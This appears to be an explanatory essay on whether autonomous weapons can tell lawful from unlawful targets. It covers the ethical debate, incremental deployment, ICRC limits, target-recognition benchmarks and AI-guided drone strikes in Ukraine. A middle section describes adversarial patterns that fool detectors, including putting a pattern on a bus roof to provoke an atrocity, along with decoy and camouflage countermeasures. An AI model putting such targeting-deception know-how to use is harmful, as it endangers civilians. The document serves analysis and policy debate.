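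His objection is convincing for atrocities, which soldiers could have chosen not to commit, but less so for honest mistakes. A soldier who takes every precaution and still misreads what he sees has not erred deliberately or negligently, and freedom to choose would not have let him avoid every such error. Requiring perfection here too would rule out soldiers as well as robots. The disagreement is then about whether it is negligent to send a weapon that will predictably shoot some civilians when every available alternative would kill more. Wood thinks it is not. Someone who believes that civilians have a right not to be targeted, even when violating that right would save more lives, could reasonably think it is.

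Sparrow accepts that machines may be capable of discrimination in some settings. He expects them to struggle in cities for the foreseeable future, but thinks they might be highly reliable, perhaps more reliable than people, against ships, tanks, self-propelled artillery and aircraft in a defined area. He bases his case for a prohibition on respect. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war an attacker must treat the enemy as a fellow human being, and that what counts as respect depends partly on shared convention, as it does with the treatment of corpses. He takes the widespread revulsion at killer robots as a sign that sending a machine to kill someone expresses contempt for the person's humanity. On this view, a robot's accuracy would not make its use acceptable.

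## Could the capacity be built step by step?

Arkin and Sparrow disagree about whether armies should use autonomous weapons, but both accept that machines may recognise some targets reliably in some places. Engineers could start with those and add harder targets and places as the technology improves. If each addition is small enough, a weapon might one day cope with the man in jeans and his rifle without anyone having to solve the whole problem at once.

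In a 2012 essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman predicted that lethal autonomous machines would enter the battlefield "one small step at a time", in response to practical problems. For example, a fighter aircraft that turns faster than a pilot can follow needs weapons that react equally fast. If an enemy can jam the radio link to a robot, its owners have a reason to cut the link and let the robot rely on its own programming.

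Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a possible sequence. The first robot could look for the signatures of enemy weapons and alert an operator, who decides whether to fire. A later version could fire unless the operator vetoes the shot. A third could fire by itself, but ask for permission when it estimates that the harm to civilians would exceed a set level.

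This is mainly a prediction about what armies will adopt, and the three lawyers use it to argue against a ban. They think no clear line separates a highly automated weapon from an autonomous one, and that anyone who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, likewise treats autonomy as a spectrum. None of this implies that machines will learn to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In the Hoover Institution essay, Anderson and Waxman call it "quite possible" that fully autonomous weapons will never meet the legal standards, though they do not want to rule out success.

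They also suggest that programmers could build the capacity itself gradually, starting with a fixed list of lawful targets, such as people who are firing at the robot, and working up to a machine that can reason from the listed targets to others with similar characteristics. How well this works depends on which characteristics the machine picks up. If most of the people on the list held rifles, it may flag anyone with a rifle, including a policeman.

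Arkin recommends introducing the technology gradually. Unlike the prediction, this recommendation requires somebody to judge that a weapon is ready before each expansion of its use.

### From missiles to people

The Phalanx gun's radar only has to measure how fast an object is moving and whether it is heading for the ship, because few harmless things approach a warship at the speed of a missile. The gun's range is only about 1.5 kilometres, and the crew decide when to activate it and can override it. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites this kind of gun as evidence that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable "in a narrow range of lawful behaviours". That reliability also depends on the gun's surroundings. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of chaff, a decoy against missiles, and several rounds hit the battleship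 *Missouri*, which had released the chaff.

The Harpy has to match a radar signal to one in its library. Airports and weather services run radars too, but their signals differ from those of air-defence radars, and civilians have no use for a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. Limiting the weapon to this one type of target therefore removes much of the difficulty of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. It does not protect people near the antenna, whom the Harpy cannot detect, so the commander who chooses the search area has to find out whether the radar stands next to a block of flats.

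Ships and armoured vehicles may emit no telltale signal, so a weapon has to recognise them by their shape or by how they reflect radar. Norway's Joint Strike Missile can search for and recognise a target without human help, and the British Brimstone missile can look for armoured vehicles with its own radar. The crew can set a Brimstone's search area before launch, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no target there. Restricting the search area works well at sea, where shipping routes are known and large merchant ships broadcast their identity. On land, a weapon that searches for tanks is more likely to come across bulldozers and buses, so it needs either better recognition or an emptier area.

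For uniformed soldiers, the closest example is a South Korean sentry robot that Anderson and Waxman described in 2012 as at or near readiness. Reports disagree about whether it can fire without an operator's approval. Such a robot detects shapes and movement. It hardly needs to recognise uniforms on the border with North Korea, because both armies keep almost everyone out of the strip between them, so almost anyone it detects there is an intruder. But North Korean soldiers have crossed that strip to defect, and a defector can have the same shape and movement as an attacker. Elsewhere, the robot would have to recognise uniforms under coats and mud, and spare army medics and chaplains.

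Armed people in plain clothes are much harder to identify as lawful targets, because the sensors must detect what someone is doing and on whose behalf. In 2014, Anderson and colleagues wrote that no existing weapon could assess civilian status as part of its own targeting decisions, and that research on this was still theoretical. Anderson and Waxman repeated that judgement in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017). In 2012 they had imagined a much simpler weapon, which identifies the source of enemy fire and fires back. The shooter would often be a lawful target, but the weapon would take no account of a family in the same house, and they thought the United States would consider it illegal. Restricting where a weapon can be used helps little against fighters in plain clothes, since they usually operate where civilians live.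 An army can order everyone to leave, but civilians who stay remain protected.

The weapon must detect when someone who matches its target profile has stopped fighting, and then hold its fire. Using it in a desert without civilians does not remove this problem, because enemy soldiers there may still be wounded or trying to surrender. A shorter mission helps only by leaving less time for this to happen. The problem can arise even for weapons that target tanks, since a tank crew can surrender too. But a crew can at least get away from the weapon's target by climbing out and walking away, which a wounded infantryman cannot do because he is the target himself.

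### Restricting use in place of recognising targets

Restriction and discrimination can partly replace each other. Suppose that a weapon examines *N* protected people or objects during a mission and wrongly flags each one with probability *f*. On average, it will misidentify

*N* × *f*

of them. Better recognition lowers *f*, while limits on place and time lower *N*. Limiting the type of target can also lower *f* without any improvement in the machine, if few civilian objects resemble the chosen type.

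A weapon that wrongly flags one civilian lorry in ten will, on average, misidentify 0.2 lorries in a stretch of desert with two of them and 100 in a town with 1,000. To misidentify as few in the town as in the desert, it would have to wrongly flag only one in 5,000.

The philosopher Burri (2018) relies on this kind of restriction in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*. She argues that the machine does not need general moral judgement, because a conscientious commander can send it only into situations where it can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. This is her reply to the argument that no programmed machine can judge correctly because nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. That argument is one of those used to support a broader claim she rejects, that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it.

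A sufficient condition is much easier to program than a full definition of a lawful target. If every civilian vessel has left an area of sea, "a large ship under way" may be enough to identify an enemy warship there, although it would be a poor general definition of a warship. The machine can miss submarines and small patrol boats without misidentifying anything. It doesn't have to distinguish warships from civilian vessels, because the commander already knows that no civilian vessels are in the area.

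Anderson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the law. They separate the human decision to deploy a weapon in particular circumstances from the decisions the weapon makes afterwards, and think that getting the first right should reduce the weapon's errors. Even ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a post from a group that campaigns against armed autonomous robots, raises the possibility that a machine could discriminate at least as well as a person in some circumstances.

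The computer scientist Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, accepts that Burri has shown such weapons to be permissible in some situations, but finds her reply unnecessarily limited. He thinks moral judgement is hard to codify because people judge inconsistently and disagree with each other, so critics are demanding more of machines than of humans. This may well explain why the rules are hard to write, but it doesn't give the machine a way to tell a shopkeeper from an insurgent. Burri's restriction is useful because it avoids the need to make that distinction.

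Her argument, however, shifts much of the difficulty to the commander, who must know that the area contains only what he thinks it does and that this will stay true until the weapon stops searching. A valley that was empty at dawn may have refugees in it by noon. The commander must also know the conditions in which the weapon works. If it recognises tanks in open country but has not been tested in woods, he cannot tell whether it will work in a valley with a few trees.

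The restriction also makes the weapon less useful, since an army whose enemy is in a city gains little from a weapon that works only in the desert. In Libya in 2011, NATO asked the United States for armed drones because its crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay long enough, to accurately target vehicles moving among civilians. Anderson and colleagues expect problems like this to increase the demand for automation, and gradual technical change to push these weapons into places where civilians are present.

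### Is success at one step evidence about the next?

Suppose a weapon completes 500 missions over the open sea without striking anything civilian. If it encountered no civilian vessels, a weapon that fired at every vessel would have the same record. The missions would show that the sensors and warhead work and that commanders chose waters without civilian vessels, but not whether the weapon can recognise a fishing boat.

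A weapon that had encountered 500 fishing boats and attacked none would have a more impressive record. That record would be good evidence about fishing boats in similar weather and some evidence about ferries. It would be weaker evidence about lorries, because the background and type of vehicle would be different. Such a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use is called a distribution shift. Still, recognising boats and lorries are similar problems, and methods engineers developed for one often help with the other.

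The step from vehicles to people in plain clothes is different because the weapon must interpret conduct as well as recognise objects. It can identify a warship, radar or tank without knowing what the crew are thinking. But recognising that a man in jeans is carrying a rifle does little to show whether he is a lawful target, and training on thousands more pictures of tanks would not help the weapon interpret his conduct.

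Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello discuss this problem in *Robotic Warfare*, a 2012 book chapter about the move from theatres of war without civilians to theatres with them. Where everyone is a fighter, a robot can often do without understanding what people believe or want. Among civilians, it needs to attribute beliefs and intentions to them, and almost any fact might be relevant. For example, a man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or escaping from a fire, and the best clue may be a siren three streets away. It would be hard to list all such clues in advance.

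*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes the related argument that a robot applying even simple ethical rules in a simple setting would have to work out which facts matter and infer what its human partners believe and intend. If that is right, the robot would face this difficulty even before it had to interpret an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

A supporter of the step-by-step approach could reply that weapons already respond to some kinds of conduct. The Phalanx reacts to an object's approach, and the Harpy reacts to radar transmissions. Firing a rifle at soldiers is also conduct, and a sensor can detect the shot. Engineers could begin with the most obvious hostile acts and work towards subtler ones, such as laying a mine or acting as a lookout.

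This shows that the line between objects and conduct is not sharp, but the cases still differ. An object approaching a ship at twice the speed of sound endangers it whatever anyone intended, while a man's path towards a patrol does not show on its own whether he endangers it. As hostile acts become subtler, physical movements reveal less and context matters more.

Another reply is to put more steps in between. Using the sequence that Anderson and colleagues describe, developers could let a machine watch a street and classify the people in it while soldiers make every decision. Comparing the machine's classifications with the soldiers' would give the developers evidence about how it handles people in plain clothes before it was allowed to fire at any of them. The soldiers would have to reach their verdicts without seeing the machine's, since they might otherwise just agree with it. Even then,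 the soldiers' verdicts can be wrong. If a soldier and the machine both mistake a lookout for a shopkeeper, their agreement would count as a success.

Progress may also come from outside the military. Anderson and colleagues point out that private industry develops much of the underlying technology for other purposes, such as driverless cars. A driverless car already has to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, which requires it to interpret conduct to some extent. That might help a weapon more than another decade of use against tanks would. But pedestrians rarely try to deceive a car, while fighters in plain clothes benefit from looking like civilians.

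Finally, an incrementalist can accept that progress may stop before the last step. Anderson and Waxman do not promise that machines will reach it, and Arkin accepts a ban if the weapons fail to reduce harm. On this view, going step by step is a sensible way to find out how far machines can get. But early success then gives little reason to expect success with people in plain clothes, and the programme depends on armies' willingness to stop when a weapon is not ready for the next step.

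### How small steps change the standard

The political scientists Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, give a reason to doubt that armies will stop. They define norms as standards of what is appropriate, and argue that military practice can change them without a treaty or public decision. Their main precedent is the armed drone. No rule prohibits drones as a category, but access to them seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states, even though it conflicts with how those states had previously understood the limits on force. Bode and Huelss expect weapons with more and more autonomous functions to similarly change what counts as an acceptable use of force, and warn that their wider deployment may become a *fait accompli*.

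This could happen to human control. Suppose operators have 60 seconds to review each target, and every new version of a weapon cuts that time by a fifth. No single cut looks like a sharp break, but after ten versions they have about six seconds. They could reach that point without anyone having decided that six seconds was enough to check whether a target was lawful. Bode and Huelss also complain that some government experts dispute whether "fully" autonomous weapons will ever exist, and so avoid the problems that gradual automation is already causing.

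Their argument is about acceptance and does not show that machines cannot improve. It does, however, make wider use weaker evidence that they have improved. Armies might begin to use autonomous weapons in towns because the weapons recognise civilians better, or because armies have become used to less checking.

But standards do not always loosen. Bode and Huelss note that states banned blinding laser weapons before the weapons were fully operational. In the Hoover Institution essay, Anderson and Waxman say that the prohibitions on submarines eroded but the ban on poison gas has survived with considerable effect. A limit on autonomous weapons might erode or survive.

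### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to military objectives by nature. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on any weapon that reacts to the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The expert group's draft text included the restriction to military objectives by nature in December 2025, but the July 2026 version left it out.

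The ICRC's reasons closely match the steps that are hardest for a machine. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not create a significant risk of violations. Its concern covers wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, so clearing civilians from an area would not resolve it. For objects, its example is a bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to change status in that time.

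Some of its other reasons would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Police forces might adopt weapons built to kill people, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire these weapons.

Anderson and colleagues object to a ban partly because they think it is very hard to set a maximum level of autonomy when the levels have no clear boundaries between them. The ICRC's proposal avoids this objection because its limits depend on the target. Anderson and colleagues also ask how a ban on lethal decisions by machines would apply to a tank with people inside. Under the ICRC's wording, a weapon that targets tanks would be allowed because its target profile represents a tank, even though the strike may kill the crew.

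Enforcement would still be difficult. A camera-guided drone that recognises tanks may need only new software to recognise people, and an inspector could not detect that change by examining the drone's camera and wings. Anderson and colleagues would also object that a permanent ban gives up the benefits of a future weapon that protects civilians better than soldiers do. The ICRC's limits would prohibit using such a weapon against people, however well it performed.

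The limits have no legal force yet. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the November review conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposing the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the result and renewed its call for a ban on systems that target people directly.

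Some armed forces are moving the other way. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. In Ukraine, drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators, much as Anderson and Waxman predicted in 2012. A British official defended the possible change by saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This argument is about military competition and does not depend on whether the weapons can tell soldiers from civilians.

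## How well do machines recognise military targets today?

Most published tests of how well machines recognise military targets use photographs, radar images or infrared images of vehicles. Tests on people are rarer, and most measure whether a machine can find a person, not whether it can tell a soldier from a civilian.

### From detection to identification

Automatic target recognition has three stages. Detection picks out the parts of an image that may contain something of interest. Classification sorts each of these into a type, such as tank or lorry. Identification narrows the type down, for instance to a Russian T-90 rather than a German Leopard 2. A modern neural network often does all three in one pass, but errors can still occur at any stage. The network can miss a tank or detect one where there is only a rock, classify a bulldozer as a tank, or identify one side's tank as the other's.

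An error rate for one stage usually covers only the objects that passed the previous stage. Suppose a system detects 90 of 100 tanks, classifies 90 per cent of those as tanks, and correctly identifies 90 per cent of those. It has identified about 73 of the 100, although its makers could truthfully report 90 per cent for each stage. A test that uses neat pictures of single vehicles does not measure detection.

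The figure of 73 also leaves out false alarms. A network flags an object when its confidence passes a set threshold, and two measures describe the result:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all real targets

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Low recall means the system misses many targets, but low precision is more dangerous to civilians because much of what the system flags is not a target. Precision also falls when real targets are rare, as in the town with one tank among 1,000 vehicles.

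Researchers often combine the two measures by averaging precision over different levels of recall, then taking the mean across all types of object. The result is called mean average precision, or mAP, and is given on a scale from 0 to 100. In most of the recent tests, the network must also draw a box around the object that overlaps enough with the correct box, and the score averages over overlap requirements from 50 to 95 per cent. An mAP of 60 does not mean that the network recognises 60 per cent of the vehicles, because it can lose points for drawing an inaccurate box around a tank that it has recognised. The score also combines results from many confidence thresholds, whereas a weapon uses only one when it fires.

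### Radar images and the Maven system

The standard test for radar has long been MSTAR, a collection of images that DARPA and the US Air Force made in the 1990s. In the usual version, a program must tell apart ten kinds of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. The training images show the vehicles from 17 degrees above the horizontal and the test images from 15 degrees. Neural networks passed 99 per cent accuracy on this version about ten years ago.

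A two-degree change in radar angle is small, and the vehicles and the radar stay much the same, so researchers also use harder versions of the test. In these, the radar points down more steeply, the vehicle is a different variant of the same model, or something partly hides it. Scores are lower on these versions, and how much lower depends on the method and the size of the change. The 99 per cent score still matters because it shows that the radar images contain enough information for the narrow task of telling those ten vehicles apart.

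Results from military use have been less impressive. Project Maven is a US programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures come from the press and don't cover how often the analysts or Maven mistook other things for tanks. The software has also had more than two years to improve since.

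### Recent scores on military vehicles

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports one of the higher recent scores. Its network had already learned from large collections of general images before it was trained on 360 photographs of military vehicles, 24 of each of 15 kinds. On new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, it reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 86.6.

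Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were easy to find and the hard part was telling similar models apart. The network might confuse a Leopard 2 with an American M1A2, which could matter a great deal to the crews. But all 15 kinds of vehicle were military, so the test does not measure how often the network would mistake a school bus for one of these tanks.

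Results were more uneven with rougher pictures. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a general image model, without any extra training, to sort 289 pictures of vehicles by function, such as military lorry or self-propelled artillery. The pictures came from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video and 88 per cent on the third, but only 45 per cent on the second. The researchers link the differences to the quality of the videos. A commander who knew only the average accuracy would not expect it to fall that low on one video. The researchers had also made the task easier by cutting out the vehicles beforehand, and the videos may have been in the model's original training data.

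In a third study, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) could rule out that last possibility because they used footage that only partners in STORE, a European defence project, can see. Drones and ground cameras had recorded it at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway, with snow, some rain, and trees in the way. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* reports tests of eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames. The best approached an average precision of 30 per cent, both from the air and from the ground, and all of them had trouble with small objects seen from the air.

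This task was easier in one respect than target discrimination, because the detectors only had to find people and vehicles, and the researchers put tanks and family cars in the same "vehicle" class. But the detectors had learned from civilian pictures, so the result does not show what an army could achieve with a large collection of its own images. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved the detectors' scores on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that a capable system still needs training on images from the military setting.

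### When the conditions change

Neural networks often rely on features that happen to appear with an object in the training pictures. If most of the tanks in those pictures stand in mud, a network may partly rely on the mud, and it will score lower on tanks in the desert. This is one reason distribution shift lowers scores so much.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured the effect on infrared cameras, which detect heat and so work at night. They trained a detector on three collections of drone footage to find vehicles, without having to tell one type from another. It scored 63.3 mAP on new images from those collections, 50.8 on a fourth, similar collection, and only 25.6 on a fifth. The drones in the fifth collection flew at 5 to 20 metres, while most of the training footage came from 40 to 120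 metres.

The score fell partly because the fifth collection is harder. Even when the researchers added real infrared images from it to the training data, the detector scored 52.3. The lack of familiar images therefore accounts for about 27 points of that last fall. Eker and colleagues recovered more than half of those points by converting ordinary colour images from the fifth collection into artificial infrared images and training the detector on those as well. An army can use the same method if it has colour images of the place where it will fight, or of somewhere very similar.

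Camouflage is a distribution shift that an enemy causes on purpose. Stein and colleagues collected 303 photographs of seven of their vehicle types under branches, netting, or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Their detector was trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles, and its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP. They then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs and retrained the detector.

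| Test photographs | Number | Trained on uncamouflaged vehicles | With artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The extra training recovered a little under half of the overall loss without making the detector worse on uncamouflaged vehicles. Simply drawing black bars across the training photographs raised the camouflage score to 62.6, so some of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. The method failed on multi-spectral camouflage, probably because the generator's training data contained few examples and it drew this type badly. After the researchers trained the generator on 14 examples, the score on that type rose to 76.5. The test sets are small, and the multi-spectral photographs cover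 only four of the seven vehicle types.

Both experiments support the view that engineers can reduce the damage from distribution shift step by step. But in both, the engineers knew which change was coming. They could draw nets on tanks because they expected nets. The results are much weaker evidence about changes nobody has foreseen.

It can be hard to work out why a system failed, and someone usually has to look through the misclassified pictures by hand for a common cause. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate this with a program that groups test pictures and describes what each group shares. It picked out disturbances that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs, but on military vehicles its descriptions of different groups overlapped. The researchers do not think it is ready to replace human inspection.

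Camouflage mostly causes missed detections, which harm no civilians. The danger is greater if the attacker lowers the weapon's detection threshold to catch more hidden tanks, because the weapon may then also flag a tractor under a tarpaulin.

### Decoys and misleading patterns

An inflatable decoy tank is designed to match the target profile, so a network that labels it a tank may be doing what it was trained to do. Hitting the decoy wastes a munition and can kill people nearby for no military gain.

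Sensors that respond to an object's material could help tell decoys from real vehicles. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a collection of 3,726 image samples of camouflaged vehicles, including metal and plastic versions of both tanks and missile vehicles. Each sample combines infrared and multispectral images with polarisation images, which record the direction in which light waves vibrate. Metal and plastic produce different readings even when the shapes are alike. An enemy can counter this, for example by putting a heater and sheet metal inside the decoy.

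Some patterns fool a network without looking like anything in particular. Researchers make them by repeatedly adjusting an image and keeping the changes that push the network towards a wrong answer. In 2019, a team at KU Leuven in Belgium found that a printed pattern held in front of the body could hide a person from a widely used detector, although a human observer would still see someone holding a colourful picture.

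Hiding a soldier in this way makes the machine miss a target. But someone could also design a pattern that makes a harmless object match a target profile. An enemy who wanted to provoke an atrocity might put such a pattern on the roof of a bus. Soldiers can fall for tricks too, but they would probably still recognise a bus with a strange poster on it.

### Finding people and judging them

About half of the 10,683 labels in the STORE footage mark people. The detectors had only one class for them, "person", so even a detector that found everyone in view would not distinguish people it may lawfully attack from those it may not. Finding people can still help protect them, since a weapon can hold fire when anyone is near its target. Missing a person is the dangerous error in that case, and the detectors did badly on small objects, including people seen from a drone. Testing whether a machine can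 tell fighters from civilians would also require someone to decide which labels are correct.

DARPA's Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme worked on that harder problem. It aimed to help troops in cities tell hostile people from bystanders before making contact with them. The idea was that machines could learn more by prompting people to react than by only watching them.

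DARPA illustrated this with a man who walks towards a military base off the normal footpaths. A drone warns him by loudspeaker, and he runs into a building. When he comes out by another door and heads for the base again, a second drone sets off a flash-bang and gives a sterner warning. If he keeps going, the system alerts a human supervisor and summarises what he has done.

Warning people and watching how they respond is a sensible way to get information that a single picture lacks. Each warning gives an innocent person a reason to turn back, so those who carry on are more likely to be hostile. But some people will carry on because they are deaf, drunk, or unable to understand the language. DARPA's public descriptions of URSA explain its goal and method but include no figure for how often it mistook bystanders for attackers, so they do not establish that a machine can tell the two apart.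 In DARPA's example, the machine did not have to do so alone, because a person received the alert.

### Machine guidance on drones in Ukraine

Much of the AI on drones in Ukraine has an easier task than recognising targets. Both sides were already using AI for the "last mile" of an attack before fully autonomous drones appeared, according to Kramer's (2026) *New York Times* investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. A remote pilot selects the target, and the software steers the drone into it. The software has to track the object as the drone approaches, but it doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a tractor.

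Outlook India (2026) reports that in June Ukraine's defence ministry announced a new generation of interceptor drones that can carry out much of an attack on an incoming drone by themselves. An operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage it, so these are not autonomous weapons.

Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. That would be a very large gain, but it comes mostly from guidance that no longer depends on a radio link the enemy can jam, so it doesn't measure how well the drones recognise targets.

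Suppose an army launches 100 drones and 75 hit the vehicles they were sent against, but 15 of those vehicles were tractors that the pilots had mistaken for military vehicles. The hit rate is 75 per cent, but only 80 per cent of the vehicles hit were correctly identified. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 90 per cent and the pilots still misidentify 20 per cent of the vehicles, the army will hit 18 tractors instead of 15.

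A few reports describe drones that chose targets themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* account in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. The same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

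If the account is right, the test is important for the history of autonomous weapons, but it provides almost no evidence about whether drones can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. If only soldiers are present, even drones that attack everything will hit only soldiers.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer reports that a small Russian drone flew towards the station, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. According to the Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic team he cites, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, but once nearby it autonomously selected the exact object to strike, most likely the propane tanks.

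The investigators had several reasons for thinking so. The drones had no antennas, so no pilot could have been steering them by radio. *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the investigation, adds that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. Ukrainian officials said it also held code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

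The claim that the drone selects its own targets depends mainly on the code, which the public knows only through the Ukrainian account of it. The other evidence could have other explanations. A drone without an antenna could be following a preset route, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's report *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The terrain pictures would also fit that explanation, and the minicomputer could be there just for navigation. The reporters saw the wreckage of two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target, according to Outlook India.

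Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, we can learn little from the strike about how well the drone recognised objects. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall, and exploded near people sheltering below. The software may have correctly recognised the propane tanks, mistaken something else for them, or not yet selected anything. The people died because the drone failed to avoid a building, and a drone with a human pilot or fixed coordinates could have failed in the same way.

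More accurate recognition would not have made the attack lawful either. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks when it tested the drones. A station that supplied an army's vehicles might be a military objective, but recognising a propane tank does not establish that. If the station was civilian, the attack would be unlawful however reliably the drone hit the tank, and the fault would lie in the target profile and with the people who chose it.

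The city's defenders are trying to make recognition harder. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software, and have put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. In this case, civilians benefit if the software recognises targets poorly.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the *New York Times* that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in attacks on fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. Neither report gives the number of attacks or how often the system chose the right object.

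### Reliable enough for what?

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a statement about a dispute with the US defence department. The department wanted to be able to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use them in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said the most advanced AI systems of the day were not reliable enough for this. He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable.

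His statement concerned large general-purpose models like Anthropic's own, not the small detectors that fit on a drone's minicomputer, and he gave no error rates. It is still noteworthy because a company that sells such models has a commercial reason to claim the opposite. The department did not dispute it with test results. A spokesman said the department had no wish to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, so the argument was mostly about whether a supplier may limit the use of its product.

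Others are more favourable to the technology. Kramer writes that drones which find their own targets can do so more precisely than a human pilot, and can be more accurate than a munition sent to fixed coordinates. He also reports that some experts think weapons should in future be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell hits whatever is there. These claims come without figures too, but they don't necessarily contradict Amodei. A drone that usually avoids hitting a bus is better than a shell that can't avoid it, but may still be too unreliable to send into a town unsupervised.

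Too little data has been published to settle how well machines recognise military targets. Liezenga and colleagues say the scarcity of public military images limits the whole field, and their own footage is not public. Stein and colleagues had to collect pictures of camouflaged vehicles from the web and found usable ones for only seven of their 15 types. KIIT-MiTA is a public collection of military drone images, but Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, point out that it does not cover the variety of real conditions. They work on thermal and night-time images to help fill the gap.

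None of the results reported for these recent vehicle tests show how often a system would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, which is the number that matters most for distinction. Armies may have measured it for their own weapons, but they have good reason to keep it secret. An enemy who learned that a weapon often mistakes buses for troop carriers could use buses as decoys, and one who learned that it fails when a tank is under a net could buy nets.

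## Can the legal categories be put into a form a machine can use?

Somebody must decide which lorries are civilian before anyone can measure how often a weapon mistakes civilian lorries for military ones. Diplomats wrote the legal categories for people to apply, and some critics doubt that anyone can put them into a form a machine can use.

Sharkey argued in 2012 that robots lack three things they would need to comply with the rule of distinction:

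- **Adequate sensors and vision.** Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers may show that something is a human being, but not much else. They cannot separate combatants from civilians, particularly in an insurgency, or recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
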